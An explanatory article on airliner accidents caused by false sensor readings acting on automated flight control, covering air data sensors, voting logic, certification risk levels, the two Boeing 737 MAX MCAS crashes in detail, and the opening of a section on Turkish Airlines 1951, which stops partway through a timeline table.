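# Aviation accidents where faulty sensors misled automated flight control

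## How aircraft sense their own flight, and what it means to be correct relative to inputs

Instruments on the outside of an airliner's fuselage sample the air. Computers convert the samples into speed, altitude and angles, and other computers use these values to move the control surfaces and set engine thrust. If a measurement is wrong and the system does not flag it, the software can do exactly what its designers specified and still endanger everyone on board.

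Several well-documented accidents began with bad measurements. The best known are the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019. In February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed shortly before landing at Amsterdam, killing nine people (Dutch Safety Board, 2010). On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. In October 2008, a Qantas A330 pitched down twice in cruise off Western Australia, injuring at least 119 people but killing no one.

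A false reading is a wrong sensor value that the receiving system treats as valid. Automation is correct relative to its inputs when it responds to its readings as specified, whether or not the readings are true. Both can occur in one flight. Two investigation reports on the A330 describe the machinery involved in unusual detail. *In-flight upset* (2011), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), covers the Qantas flight, and *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French investigation authority (BEA), covers Air France 447.

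### The sensors

Angle of attack (AoA) is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. People easily confuse it with pitch, the angle between the nose and the horizon. An aircraft whose nose points 5° above the horizon while it sinks along a path 10° below the horizon meets the air at roughly 15°, although the view from the cockpit suggests a gentle climb. Lift grows with AoA up to a critical angle. Beyond that angle, the flow over the wing becomes turbulent and lift drops. This is called a stall, and it can happen with the engines running normally. Lowering the nose reduces AoA and ends the stall, which is why stall protection systems push the nose down.

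A small vane on the side of the forward fuselage measures AoA by turning with the airflow. On an A330, AoA normally ranges from 1° to 10° and is usually 2° or 3° in cruise. Most airliners do not display AoA to their pilots, as the ATSB notes, so the pilots cannot see directly when a reading is absurd.

An aircraft computes its airspeed from two pressures. A forward-facing probe called a pitot tube measures total pressure, the pressure of the air that rams into it. Ports in the fuselage measure static pressure, the pressure of the undisturbed air. At low speeds, total pressure exceeds static pressure by ½ρv², where ρ is the density of the air and v the airspeed, so a computer can solve for v. At jet speeds, the formula needs a correction for compression. If ice blocks the tube, the measured total pressure can fall towards the static pressure, and the computed airspeed then falls too, even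 if the aircraft has not slowed down.

The damage spreads, because other quantities depend on the same pressures. The BEA worked through the case of an A330-200 cruising at Mach 0.8 (80% of the speed of sound) into a 30-knot headwind, when icing in the pitot tube cuts the computed Mach number to 0.3:

| Quantity | True value | Computed value |
|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Altitude | 35,000 ft | about 34,700 ft |
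| Calibrated airspeed | 272 knots | 97 knots |
| Outside air temperature | −54 °C | −31 °C |
| True airspeed | 461 knots | 182 knots |
| Wind | 30-knot headwind | 249-knot tailwind |

The aircraft measures its ground speed by other means, and that speed is still correct at 431 knots. To calculate the wind, the computer subtracts the false airspeed from the ground speed and attributes the whole 249-knot difference to a tailwind. A person who knew the weather would reject that figure at once, but a computer does so only if its designers programmed it to check the wind against the weather.

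A radio altimeter measures height above the ground by sending radio waves down and picking up the echo. Ordinary altitude comes from static pressure and does not account for the terrain. The automation needs height above the ground in the last moments of an approach, when it reduces thrust for touchdown.

Most of the other measurements pass through an air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU), a computer that turns sensor signals into speed, altitude, AoA and attitude for other systems. The A330 has three, each with its own AoA vane and pitot tube. One part of the unit handles air data, and the inertial part tracks position and orientation from acceleration and rotation. Nearly every air data value is a new measurement, so an error in one does not carry over to the next, but inertial values are calculated from earlier ones, so errors persist. Each unit supplies about 90 flight parameters to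 the pilots' displays, the autopilot and the flight control computers, so a faulty ADIRU can send wrong data to all of them at once.

### The controls

Two surfaces at the tail control pitch. The elevators are hinged flaps that make short-term changes. The stabilizer is the horizontal surface in front of them. On these aircraft the whole stabilizer can tilt, so the elevators do not have to stay deflected for long periods. MCAS, the function involved in the two 737 MAX crashes, moves the stabilizer.

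The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a flight path. The autothrottle (Airbus calls its version autothrust) sets engine thrust, usually to hold a speed.

Most of the pilots' controls on the A330 have no mechanical linkage to the control surfaces. When a pilot moves a sidestick, a flight control computer calculates how far each surface should move, following what Airbus calls a control law. Normal law provides full protection by limiting AoA, pitch, bank, structural load and excess speed. According to the BEA, the aircraft cannot stall while the AoA protection works, even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law lacks AoA protection but keeps an audible stall warning. In direct law, the surfaces move in proportion to the stick.

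The strong claim that an aircraft "cannot stall" depends on its angle-of-attack vanes as much as on its software. In cruise at Mach 0.8, an A330's angle of attack is only about 1.5° below the stall warning threshold, which leaves little room for measurement error.

### Comparing one reading with another

One defence against sensor failure is for a unit to label its own output. On the A330, each value is sent with a status field, and the receiving computers ignore any value marked as invalid. A false reading gets past this check when it is labelled "normal operation".

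The next defence is redundancy, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for certifying aircraft systems, as the presence of more than one independent means of performing a function. With two sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement but can't identify which sensor is wrong from the readings alone. With three, it can vote by comparing the readings and discarding the one that disagrees with the other two.

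For airspeed, the A330's flight control computers normally use the median of three values. If one value differs too much from the others, the computers reject it and average the remaining two. If those two then diverge, the computers reject both and switch to a form of alternate law. The computers also compare the voted speed with its recent values, and a fall of more than 30 knots within one second triggers the same switch. That would be a deceleration of about 1.6 g, which no airliner reaches in cruise.

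A short proof shows that voting by median tolerates one bad reading out of three. Let x be the true value and δ (delta) the largest harmless error. If at least two of the three readings lie within δ of x, the median does too. If the median were above x + δ, the largest reading would be as well, so two readings would be bad, contradicting the premise. The same argument rules out a median below x − δ.

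So the vote is reliable as long as no two sensors are wrong at the same time. If two agree on a wrong value, the vote rejects the good sensor. Airbus had foreseen this for AoA on the A330. The ATSB explains that if two AoA values deviated similarly at the same time, the computers would reject the correct value and use the average of the two incorrect ones. Airbus considered such a double failure "extremely improbable", a term with an official meaning in certification. How improbable it is depends on whether the sensors fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause, such as icing, makes several supposedly independent sensors fail together. The FAA therefore treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

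### Correct relative to inputs

The central idea can now be put formally. Let x be the true state of the aircraft, y the reading, and K the controller, so that K(y) is the command it issues. For any state s, let A(s) be the set of commands that are acceptable when the aircraft really is in state s. Suppose engineers show, by testing or by proof, that the controller responds properly to every reading:

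K(y) ∈ A(y) for every y.

The people on board need something else:

K(y) ∈ A(x).

If y = x, the two statements coincide. Real sensors are never exact, so a sensible design adds a margin: each command K(y) must be acceptable in every state within δ of y. That yields the actual guarantee:

if |y − x| ≤ δ, then K(y) ∈ A(x).

The guarantee applies only when the reading is within δ of the truth. Beyond that, the command may be harmless or fatal, and further testing of K against its specification cannot show which.

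For example, suppose that a stall-protection system pushes the nose down whenever the AoA reading exceeds 14°, that the wing stalls at 16°, and that ordinary flying never takes AoA above 10°. The system is safe if the reading is up to 4° too high, because a true AoA of 10° then reads as no more than 14° and doesn't trigger a push. It is also safe if the reading is less than 2° too low, because the push still begins before the stall.

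If the true angle of attack is 3° but the sensor reads 24°, the system pushes the nose down on an aircraft that is nowhere near a stall. An engineer who fed 24° into the same computer on a test bench would see the same command and mark the test as passed.

The error also disables the feedback that would normally end the push. With a good vane, lowering the nose reduces AoA, and the command stops when the reading drops below 14°. With a constant error of 21°, the reading does not fall to 14° until the true AoA reaches −7°. If the vane has jammed at a reading of 24°, the command never stops by itself. If the error is in the opposite direction, so that the vane reads 6° at a true AoA of 17°, the wing has stalled and the system does nothing.

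A system can be correct relative to its inputs and still be badly designed, as one that pushes the nose down on the strength of a single vane may well be. Engineers have a standard distinction for locating such a defect. In the ATSB's account, verification means ensuring that a product meets its requirements, while validation means ensuring that the requirements themselves are sufficiently correct and complete. The invented rule passes verification, but its requirements are incomplete because nobody wrote one for what to do when the vane is wrong. The ATSB reached much the same diagnosis for the Qantas flight. The pitch-down commands were consistent with the operational logic of the flight control system, so the investigators examined how Airbus had developed that logic. They also cite a general view among engineers that, for all but the simplest systems, nobody can guarantee that every requirement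 is correct.

### When the assumption fails

The effect of a bad measurement depends on the checks between the sensor and the control surface. In the simplest cases no check is effective, and the automation acts on a single false reading, as MCAS did with AoA. On the Turkish Airlines flight, the left radio altimeter read −8 feet while the aircraft was still on approach, and the autothrottle reduced thrust as it would just before touchdown. Dekker (2023), in a human factors report on the accident, stresses that the cockpit had no warning, light or failure flag for the altimeter fault, and that the autopilot meanwhile kept tracking the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the descent to the runway. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the beam with so little thrust. Each system was correct relative to its inputs, but together they slowed the aircraft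 and increased its AoA.

In other cases, the system checks sensors by voting, but the false reading still gets through. Two sensors can fail in the same way and outvote a good one, as in the double AoA failure that Airbus had considered. A gap in the voting procedure can also let through false data from a single source. On the Qantas flight, one ADIRU produced brief spikes in its AoA data, and because of their timing they got past a comparison that had worked over millions of flight hours.

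The automation may instead detect the conflict, disconnect and hand control to the pilots. This happened on Air France 447 after ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot tubes. In formal terms, a handover is a reasonable response to the failure of the assumption, because the automation stops issuing commands based on y. But the pilots must then estimate x themselves, partly from displays that use the same bad measurements, and they have less protection against a stall than before.

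A single flight can move from one of these outcomes to another. After the second pitch-down, the Qantas aircraft's computers switched to alternate law and remained in it until landing.

### How much risk certification permits

Aviation authorities do not demand that failures never happen. They require severe ones to be rare. The FAA sorts failure conditions by their effects and sets a permitted average probability for each class. The three that bear on these accidents are:

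| Class | Typical effects | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or increase in crew workload; possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less (1 in 100,000) |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; crew too burdened to perform reliably; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | about 10⁻⁷ or less (1 in 10 million) |
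| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less (1 in 1 billion) |

Certification rules require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". Under a separate rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, and designers must assume that any component can fail on any flight, however reliable it is. A false reading from one sensor should therefore never be enough to bring down an aircraft.

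A failure's class determines its permitted probability, and the class depends in part on what analysts expect the pilots to do. If analysts can rely on a crew to counter an unwanted nose-down command within seconds, the failure may count as major. If the crew would lose the aircraft, the failure is catastrophic, and the permitted probability is 10,000 times smaller. The FAA allows credit for pilot action but warns applicants not to use it in place of appropriate design, and tells them to consider crews who respond late or not at all.

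Failure-rate calculations also suit some defects better than others. Engineers can estimate how often a vane or a circuit fails, but a missing requirement has no failure rate to estimate. In 1988 guidance quoted by the ATSB, the FAA acknowledged that it was "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after development and testing. The authorities instead accepted a disciplined development process for software, with stricter requirements for more critical functions.

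### What an accident report can establish

Accident investigators write reports to prevent future accidents. The ATSB describes its object as identifying and reducing safety-related risk, and both it and the BEA disclaim any intention to apportion blame or liability. The ATSB therefore uses the term "contributing safety factor" for, roughly, something without which the accident would probably not have happened or would have been less serious. One accident can have many such factors, including a false reading, a gap in the software and an unfastened seat belt. A thorough investigation of one case can prove that a sequence of events is possible and often show how it works. For example, Airbus fed AoA spikes into a simulation of the Qantas flight and reproduced the recorded elevator movements. But one case cannot show how often such a sequence happens. The Qantas flight was classed as an accident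 because some people on board were seriously hurt, and at least 60 passengers had their seat belts unfastened. If everyone had been strapped in, the same fault might have been classed as a less serious event. A collection of crashes also cannot show how often pilots cope with a false reading, because it leaves out the flights on which they coped.

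## The two 737 MAX crashes: MCAS acting on one failed sensor

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed into farmland south-east of Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s only a few months old. On each flight, a false reading from the left angle-of-attack vane caused MCAS to repeatedly tilt the stabilizer nose-down. The right vane was working on both flights, but MCAS did not use its readings.

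### Why Boeing added MCAS

As an airliner approaches a stall, the pilot should have to pull harder and harder to keep raising the nose, because the growing resistance serves as a warning. The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit further forward. At high angles of attack, their casings generate lift ahead of the wing, which helps raise the nose and reduces the force the pilot needs. MCAS offset this by tilting the stabilizer nose-down, so that the pilot had to pull harder. Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like its predecessors when the nose was too high, according to *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019).

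Boeing designed MCAS to activate when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, at an angle of attack well above any in a normal passenger flight. If the angle-of-attack vanes had always read correctly, few airline crews would ever have experienced an activation.

### The original logic

A detailed description of the software as Boeing first delivered it appears in EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the work of Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau. MCAS went through these steps:

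1. The left vane feeds the left ADIRU, which passes the angle of attack to the left flight control computer. The right side has its own vane, ADIRU and computer.
2. Both flight control computers contain MCAS, but only one of them at a time may command the trim motor, which moves the stabilizer. The left computer takes this role when the aircraft powers up, and the two then alternate from flight to flight. MCAS therefore normally relies on one vane for a whole flight.
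3. MCAS activates if the autopilot is off, the flaps are up and the AoA reading exceeds a threshold that depends on the Mach number.
4. It tilts the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27° per second. The size of the movement depends on the AoA reading and the Mach number.
5. If the reading then falls below a reset threshold, MCAS returns the stabilizer to roughly where it was.
6. If a pilot presses the electric trim switches on the control wheel, the MCAS command stops at once. Five seconds after the pilot lets go, MCAS resets. If the reading is still high, it issues a new nose-down command.

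On Ethiopian 302, the first MCAS activation lasted nine seconds and moved the stabilizer from 4.6 to 2.1 units on the cockpit scale, where one unit is one degree. That fits MCAS's rate of 0.27 degrees per second, which gives about 2.4 degrees in nine seconds. The scale runs from 0 (fully nose-down) to about 17, with neutral at 4, so two movements of that size, with little correction in between, would have used up all the nose-down travel. MCAS used the trim rate meant for flaps extended, which is three times as fast as automatic trim normally runs with the flaps up.

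The reset in step 6 rested on an assumption about people. Boeing's engineers expected a crew that met an unwanted nose-down movement to trim the aircraft all the way back to neutral. Let sₙ be the stabilizer position before the nth activation, mₙ the movement that MCAS makes, and pₙ the pilot's correction. Then

sₙ₊₁ = sₙ − mₙ + pₙ.

If the angle-of-attack vane is stuck at a high value, the cycle never ends by itself, and the aircraft stays in trim only if the pilot's trim input (pₙ) matches MCAS's (mₙ) every time. Any shortfall carries over to the next cycle. The pilot's input also resets MCAS, so MCAS pushes the nose down again five seconds after a partial correction.

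Boeing had also removed an older safeguard. On every 737, pulling the control column back trips a switch that blocks nose-down trim, so a pilot who instinctively pulls against a runaway stabilizer also stops it. MCAS was designed to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing modified the switching module on the first officer's side to keep the column from interrupting the trim while MCAS was active. Pilots could still override MCAS with the electric trim switches or with either of two cutout switches on the centre console, which remove power from the trim motor. Without the motor, pilots must turn a wheel beside their seats by hand, about 15 turns for each degree of stabilizer movement.

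### Comparisons the aircraft made and MCAS did not

Each vane drives two resolvers, devices that turn its rotation into an electrical signal. One resolver supplies the ADIRU and, through it, MCAS. The other supplies a computer that triggers the stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column to warn of a stall. Having two resolvers guards against the failure of one, but a faulty vane corrupts both signals. The same fault can then set off both MCAS and a false stall warning, which can make the nose-down movement seem justified to the crew.

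The air data inertial reference unit rejected an angle-of-attack signal if the voltage was zero, the amplitude was out of range, or the angle was beyond the vane's mechanical stops. These checks tested the hardware but not whether an airliner could be flying at the measured angle, so the unit accepted a reading of 74.5° on Ethiopian 302.

Other systems on the same aircraft do compare data from the left and right sensors. The display computers show "IAS DISAGREE" when the two airspeeds differ by more than 5 knots for five seconds, and "ALT DISAGREE" when the altitudes differ by more than 200 feet for five seconds. The flight management computer stops issuing thrust targets if air data from the two sides differ too much. Boeing had also specified an "AOA DISAGREE" alert for when the vanes differ by 10° or more for ten seconds, but the display software showed it only on aircraft with an optional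 AoA indicator, which about 20% of airlines bought. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, within months of the first deliveries, concluded that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for the third quarter of 2020. Ethiopian Airlines had not bought the indicator, so its crew did not have the alert. The alert would have had limited value anyway, because its procedure at the time called for no action.

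A disagreement between the two angle-of-attack vanes was reason enough to keep MCAS inactive, even though comparing them could not show which was wrong. Inaction would leave the control column somewhat light in a part of the flight envelope that airliners rarely enter, while acting on a false reading would command the nose down close to the ground. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing redesigned MCAS to activate only if both vanes agree.

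### Lion Air 610

The trouble on the Lion Air aircraft began with a different fault. Bellamy (2019) recounts that on 26 October 2018, during a flight from Tianjin in China to Manado in Indonesia, the captain's display showed warning flags for speed and altitude. On a MAX, those flags replace a value when its source has marked the data as invalid, so the aircraft had detected the problem and was not displaying the bad numbers.

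On 28 October, mechanics replaced the left AoA sensor with a second-hand unit to fix a fault that the aircraft had been able to detect. Xtra Aerospace, a repair company in Miramar, Florida, had received the replacement for maintenance in 2017, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *737 Max crash report finds blame* (2019), and on the accident flight it read 21° differently from the right sensor. Investigators thought an error at Xtra was the most likely cause, and the FAA revoked the company's repair certificate. Lion Air's mechanics did not notice the offset when they installed the sensor. Its electrical output was normal, so the ADIRU could not detect the error and did not mark the data as invalid.

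The next flight, also on 28 October, carried passengers to Jakarta with the faulty sensor still in place. MCAS activated, and the pilots struggled to control the pitch. They eventually used the cutout switches to cut power to the trim motor, trimmed by hand and reached Jakarta. A summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), records that their entry in the defect log was incomplete. Nobody corrected the fault overnight. The crew that took over in the morning therefore did not know that cutting power to the trim motor had worked.

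Flight 610 ran into difficulties immediately after leaving Jakarta for Pangkal Pinang. About ten minutes later the captain handed control to the first officer, according to *What The Lion Air Report Tells Us About MAX* (2019), a trade article reposted on the blog Gramsluftfartsblogg. MCAS kept activating and the aircraft entered its final dive. The timing is consistent with the reset logic, since a crew could counter MCAS for as long as someone fully trimmed out each movement. The aircraft had stayed in the air for ten minutes, but a pilot taking over mid-cycle has to grasp at once that the trim switch must be held until the load on the column is gone. The investigators also found several signs of weakness in the first officer's training.

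Nobody had trained or briefed Lion Air's crews on MCAS, so neither pilot could have recognised it by name. In its summary, KNKT calls MCAS an "undisclosed automatic pitch down system" and blames the loss of control on its reliance on the faulty sensor alone for data. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reported from an advance copy that the investigators also concluded Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after the faults on its earlier flights, and that they found 31 pages missing from its maintenance logs for October.

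### Ethiopian 302

The captain of Ethiopian 302 was 29 years old and had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in total. Their airline had received the warning about MCAS that Boeing issued after the Lion Air crash.

The take-off run was normal. At 05:38:44, just after lift-off, the two vanes began to disagree. The left reading dipped to 11.1°, rose to 35.7° and then jumped to 74.5° within three quarters of a second, while the right one never exceeded 15.3°. The left stick shaker started and continued almost until the end of the flight. Because the ADIRU uses AoA to correct its pressure measurements, the captain's airspeed and altitude began to read low. The yaw damper, which suppresses side-to-side oscillations, most probably responded more weakly, and after a while the aircraft was rocking gently from side to side.

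The autopilot acted next on the false reading. The captain engaged it on the third attempt, at 05:39:23, and the crew later selected a speed of 238 knots. But a computer had calculated a minimum safe speed from the false AoA. BEA, whose investigators took part in the inquiry, put that speed above 340 knots, the aircraft's maximum permitted speed. The autopilot used the false minimum as its target and lowered the nose to accelerate. It disconnected after 32 seconds, before MCAS had activated, with the aircraft descending at about 1,400 feet per minute.

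The comparison of left and right air data did work, but the result made matters worse. The flight management computer found that the two airspeeds differed too much and stopped sending valid commands to the autothrottle, which stayed in standby mode and left the engines at take-off thrust. This too was a handover, but the crew received no explicit alert. Their only clue was a small "ARM" on the display where "N1", the usual climb mode, should have appeared.

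At 05:39:45 the captain called for the flaps to come up. They reached the retracted position at 05:40:00, and with the autopilot off and the AoA reading still very high, every condition for MCAS was met. The stabilizer positions that the EAIB took from the flight recorder show what followed:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabilizer (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | First MCAS activation, 9 seconds | 4.6 → 2.1 |
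| 05:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up for about 2 seconds | 2.1 → 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | Second activation, about 7 seconds, which the captain interrupts and reverses with 9 seconds of trim | back to 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | Crew moves the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | Third MCAS command; the motor has no power | 2.3 |
| 05:43:11 | Power restored; two very short nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | Fourth activation, about 5 seconds | 2.3 → 1.0 |

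The captain trimmed for nine seconds, which reversed the second activation but none of the first. The first officer twice suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. The switches stopped MCAS, but they also froze the stabilizer more than two units below its position before the first activation. To hold the nose up, the pilots had to pull on the column with an average force of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes.

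The crew tried to move the stabilizer with the manual trim wheel. At 05:41:49 the cockpit voice recorder picked up a click like that of the wheel's folding handle, and about five seconds later the first officer reported that it was not working. Returning the stabilizer to 4.6 units would have taken about 35 turns of the wheel. The wheel was hard to turn because of the load on the stabilizer, which grows roughly with the square of the airspeed. With the engines still at take-off thrust, the aircraft had accelerated to between 360 and 375 knots. At 367 knots the air exerts about 2.4 times as much force as at the 238 knots the crew had selected.

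At 05:43:08 the captain said "Put them up", and the recorder picked up a sound like the cutout switches returning to normal. The crew then tried to engage the autopilot. This might have saved them, because MCAS is inactive while the autopilot is flying, but the autopilot won't engage if a pilot is pushing or pulling the column with more than 5 pounds of force. Two brief electric trim inputs followed, and five seconds later MCAS activated for the last time. The pitch fell from 0.5° above the horizon to 7.8° below it in three and a half seconds. The recordings end 23 seconds after MCAS activated, with the aircraft more than 40° nose-down at about 500 knots.

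### What broke the left vane

The investigators agree that the reading was false but disagree about why. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off. The BEA agreed, based on wind-tunnel tests, modelling and an analysis of how the part could break, all by the sensor's manufacturer, Collins Aerospace. According to the BEA, the only scenario that fitted the data was an impact that separated the vane at the hub and broke the wires of the heater inside it. Collins presented these results to the EAIB in Addis Ababa in September 2019.

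The EAIB did not accept that a bird had struck the vane. Its investigators walked the ground beside the runway near the point where the readings had begun to diverge and found neither a bird nor any piece of the vane. Staff posted along the runway to scare birds away had not found remains either. The bureau complained that Collins had never examined the aircraft's wiring as Boeing had installed it, and listed untested possibilities, including damaged wiring, poor grounding and electromagnetic interference. It also pointed to earlier faults that it said a bird could not explain. Eighteen days after delivery, pilots had reported erratic altitude and vertical speed indications and a rolling motion under autopilot. Shortly before the accident, the auxiliary power unit had shut itself down and a power outlet in the cockpit had failed.

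The EAIB's own timeline supports a bird strike. The angle readings diverged at 05:38:44, and a caution light for the anti-ice system came on at 05:38:48. The circuit that monitors the vane's heater lights that warning three to five seconds after the current drops, so the heater must have lost its current within about a second of the first divergence. A bird strike that broke off the vane would also have cut its heater wires. A wiring fault could also have cut the heater and corrupted the angle signal together, but nobody has produced evidence of one, and neither a dead power outlet nor an auxiliary power unit is related to the vane. The failure to find debris is weak evidence against a bird strike, because debris from an aircraft at take-off speed can land well outside the strip that the team searched. The bureau is right, though, that Collins was testing its own product and did not look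 beyond it.

The dispute affects who is to blame, since Boeing would have been responsible for defective wiring but not for a bird strike. It doesn't change the analysis of MCAS, because in either case the ADIRU passed on a false reading as valid and MCAS acted on it.

### The argument over the crew

BEA classifies the accident on its own website under four headings, in order: damage to an AoA probe, inappropriate crew actions, activation of MCAS, and loss of control with collision with the ground. The EAIB's final report gave a single probable cause, the activation of MCAS, and according to the BEA its contributing factors also concerned only MCAS. The French investigators asked for the following to be added:

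- Before MCAS ever activated, the crew failed to carry out the stall recovery manoeuvre and the checklist for unreliable airspeed.
- The captain kept trying to engage the autopilot, contrary to the stall procedure.
- The crew made too little use of electric trim to relieve the column forces after MCAS had moved the stabilizer.
- The captain didn't reduce thrust when the speed became excessive, and the forces on the column and the trim wheel became unmanageable.
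- The airline had circulated the information about MCAS solely through a document system called Logipad, which could not show whether pilots had read or understood it.

The NTSB made similar criticisms. It took what it called the "unusual step" of publishing its comments itself because the EAIB had left them out of the final report (NTSB, 2022). It also said the Ethiopian finding that crews had lacked documentation on MCAS was misleading, since Boeing had informed every MAX operator four months before the crash. The EAIB had itself concluded that the pilots knew of Boeing's directive, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

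In a passage quoted in Aviation Week's *French, U.S. Investigators*, the EAIB defended the crew by arguing that designers assume pilots can quickly diagnose an abnormal situation and choose the right response, but that a sufficiently unusual one can overwhelm them. Despite its dispute with the EAIB, the BEA partly agreed. It described the stick shaker and caution light as destabilising, thought the first officer was probably overwhelmed from the start, and noted that the crew most probably never saw the airspeed and altitude alerts. But it criticised the EAIB for not investigating why the pilots behaved as they did, including the role of their training.

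Some of the criticisms are stronger than others. The unreliable-airspeed checklist called for the crew to disconnect the autopilot and autothrottle, set the pitch to 10° and reduce the engines to 80%, but they stayed at 94%. If the crew had followed it, the aircraft would have flown more slowly, with lighter loads on the column and the wheel, and hand trimming might have been possible. But the checklist would not have kept MCAS from activating once the flaps came up with the autopilot off, and MCAS caused the nose-down trim that the crew could not undo because of the aircraft's speed.

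The criticism about trim is more serious. The captain's nine-second input moved the stabilizer at about a fifth of a unit per second. At that rate, about eleven seconds of uninterrupted trim after the power came back would have restored it to 4.6 units, leaving the crew five seconds to cut the power again, so recovery was physically possible almost to the end. In Boeing's engineering simulator, crews found it instinctive to trim for as long as they felt a heavy load on the column, though they acknowledged that so much trimming was not very common in normal flight. But those crews were not in danger of crashing, and controlled tests are needed to establish how pilots behave when such a fault surprises them.

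### Design, maintenance or crew

Maintenance failures are a strong explanation for the Lion Air 610 crash, but they do not explain Ethiopian 302. Calibrating the sensor correctly in Florida, checking it properly after installation, or recording the defects fully in the log would probably have saved the Lion Air passengers. None of these failures occurred in Addis Ababa. The EAIB cited earlier reports of electrical problems as a clue to defects in the aircraft, but it did not accuse Ethiopian's mechanics of installing a bad sensor.

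The crews' actions help explain both crashes. The pilots on the Lion Air flight that crashed did not know that MCAS existed. The Ethiopian pilots had Boeing's directive and used the cutout switches within 40 seconds of the first activation, but still died. The crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft on 28 October survived without having heard of MCAS. Knowing about the system therefore did not determine which of the three crews survived. Three flights are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that recovery was possible and that designers could not count on it.

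John Lauber, a former NTSB member and later a safety executive at Airbus, argued in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that blaming only Boeing misses important safety lessons. He is right about the airline, because the weakness of Logipad would have mattered with any aircraft and any bulletin.

Those who stress the design hold that MCAS made a survivable sensor fault fatal. Ethiopia's transport minister, Dagmawit Moges, said in Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737* (2022) that MCAS had "repeatedly pitched the nose of the airplane down" until the pilot lost control. Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of accident investigation at the FAA, told the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) that the Indonesian report confirmed that Boeing had failed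 to ensure a safe design and that the FAA had failed to catch it. The FAA's later review also supports this view. FAA (2022) lists the use of a single AoA sensor first among the MAX's safety issues, followed by the reset that let MCAS repeat its command.

The design explanation is the best supported of the three. The two accidents involved different airlines and crews, and the evidence points to different causes of sensor failure, a workshop error in one case and probably a bird in the other. In both, MCAS moved a powerful control surface based on a single vane's reading and did so again after each correction. Before the flaps came up on Ethiopian 302, the false reading set off a stall warning, misled the autopilot and left the engines at high thrust, yet the aircraft remained controllable. Certification rules require that no single failure be catastrophic, and a broken or miscalibrated vane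 is a single failure. Boeing relied on the pilots to counter it with the trim switch. The crews' performance was therefore part of the accidents, but so much depended on it because of the design.

The US Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA about MCAS, and at first agreed to defer the prosecution. In November 2025, a federal judge in Texas dismissed the charge before trial at the department's request.

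## Autothrottles and autopilots that followed one wrong reading

Three other accidents developed with much less warning than those involving MCAS, which pilots could feel as the control column grew heavy and the nose dropped. In each, an autothrottle or autopilot used a false reading to reach or hold an ordinary target, such as a selected speed or altitude, and the aircraft slowed until it stalled. Birgenair flight 301 crashed off the Dominican Republic in 1996, Turkish Airlines flight 1951 near Amsterdam in 2009 and Air Algérie flight 5017 in Mali in 2014. The crashes killed 314 people in total.

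### Turkish Airlines 1951

Three pilots were in the cockpit of the Boeing 737-800 that left Istanbul for Amsterdam on 25 February 2009. The first officer, who was flying, had come from the Turkish Air Force with about 4,000 flight hours and was making his 17th airline flight under supervision. The captain was his instructor, and a safety pilot watched from the seat behind them. The fullest account of the crash is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

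The aircraft had two radio altimeters. The left one supplied the captain's display and the autothrottle, while the right one supplied the first officer's display and the right-hand autopilot, which was flying the aircraft. The left altimeter began giving wrong heights soon after take-off, at about 400 feet, and on the approach it read −8 feet. The autothrottle would have switched to the right altimeter if the left one had reported a fault, but the left one labelled its reading as normal.

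For the last seconds of a landing, this autothrottle has a mode called "retard flare", which closes the throttles while the autopilot lifts the nose for touchdown. The mode engages when four conditions hold together:

- The radio height is below 27 feet.
- The flaps are extended beyond 12.5 degrees.
- The autothrottle is controlling speed.
- The autopilot is not in a mode for reaching or holding a selected altitude.

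At 2,000 feet, the false height already met the first condition, and the crew's normal preparations for landing had met the next two. Only altitude hold kept the mode from engaging. Air traffic control had lined the aircraft up with the runway from 5.5 nautical miles out, although its procedures called for at least 6.2 at that altitude, so the aircraft was above the glideslope and had to descend to reach it. When the crew selected a descent of 1,400 feet per minute, the autopilot left altitude hold and the thrust levers moved to idle.

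| Time | Height | Airspeed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09 | 2,000 ft | about 175 knots | Aircraft turns onto the runway's centreline |
| by 10:24:23 | 2,000 ft | about 168 knots | Descent begins, "RETARD" appears on both displays, thrust goes to idle |
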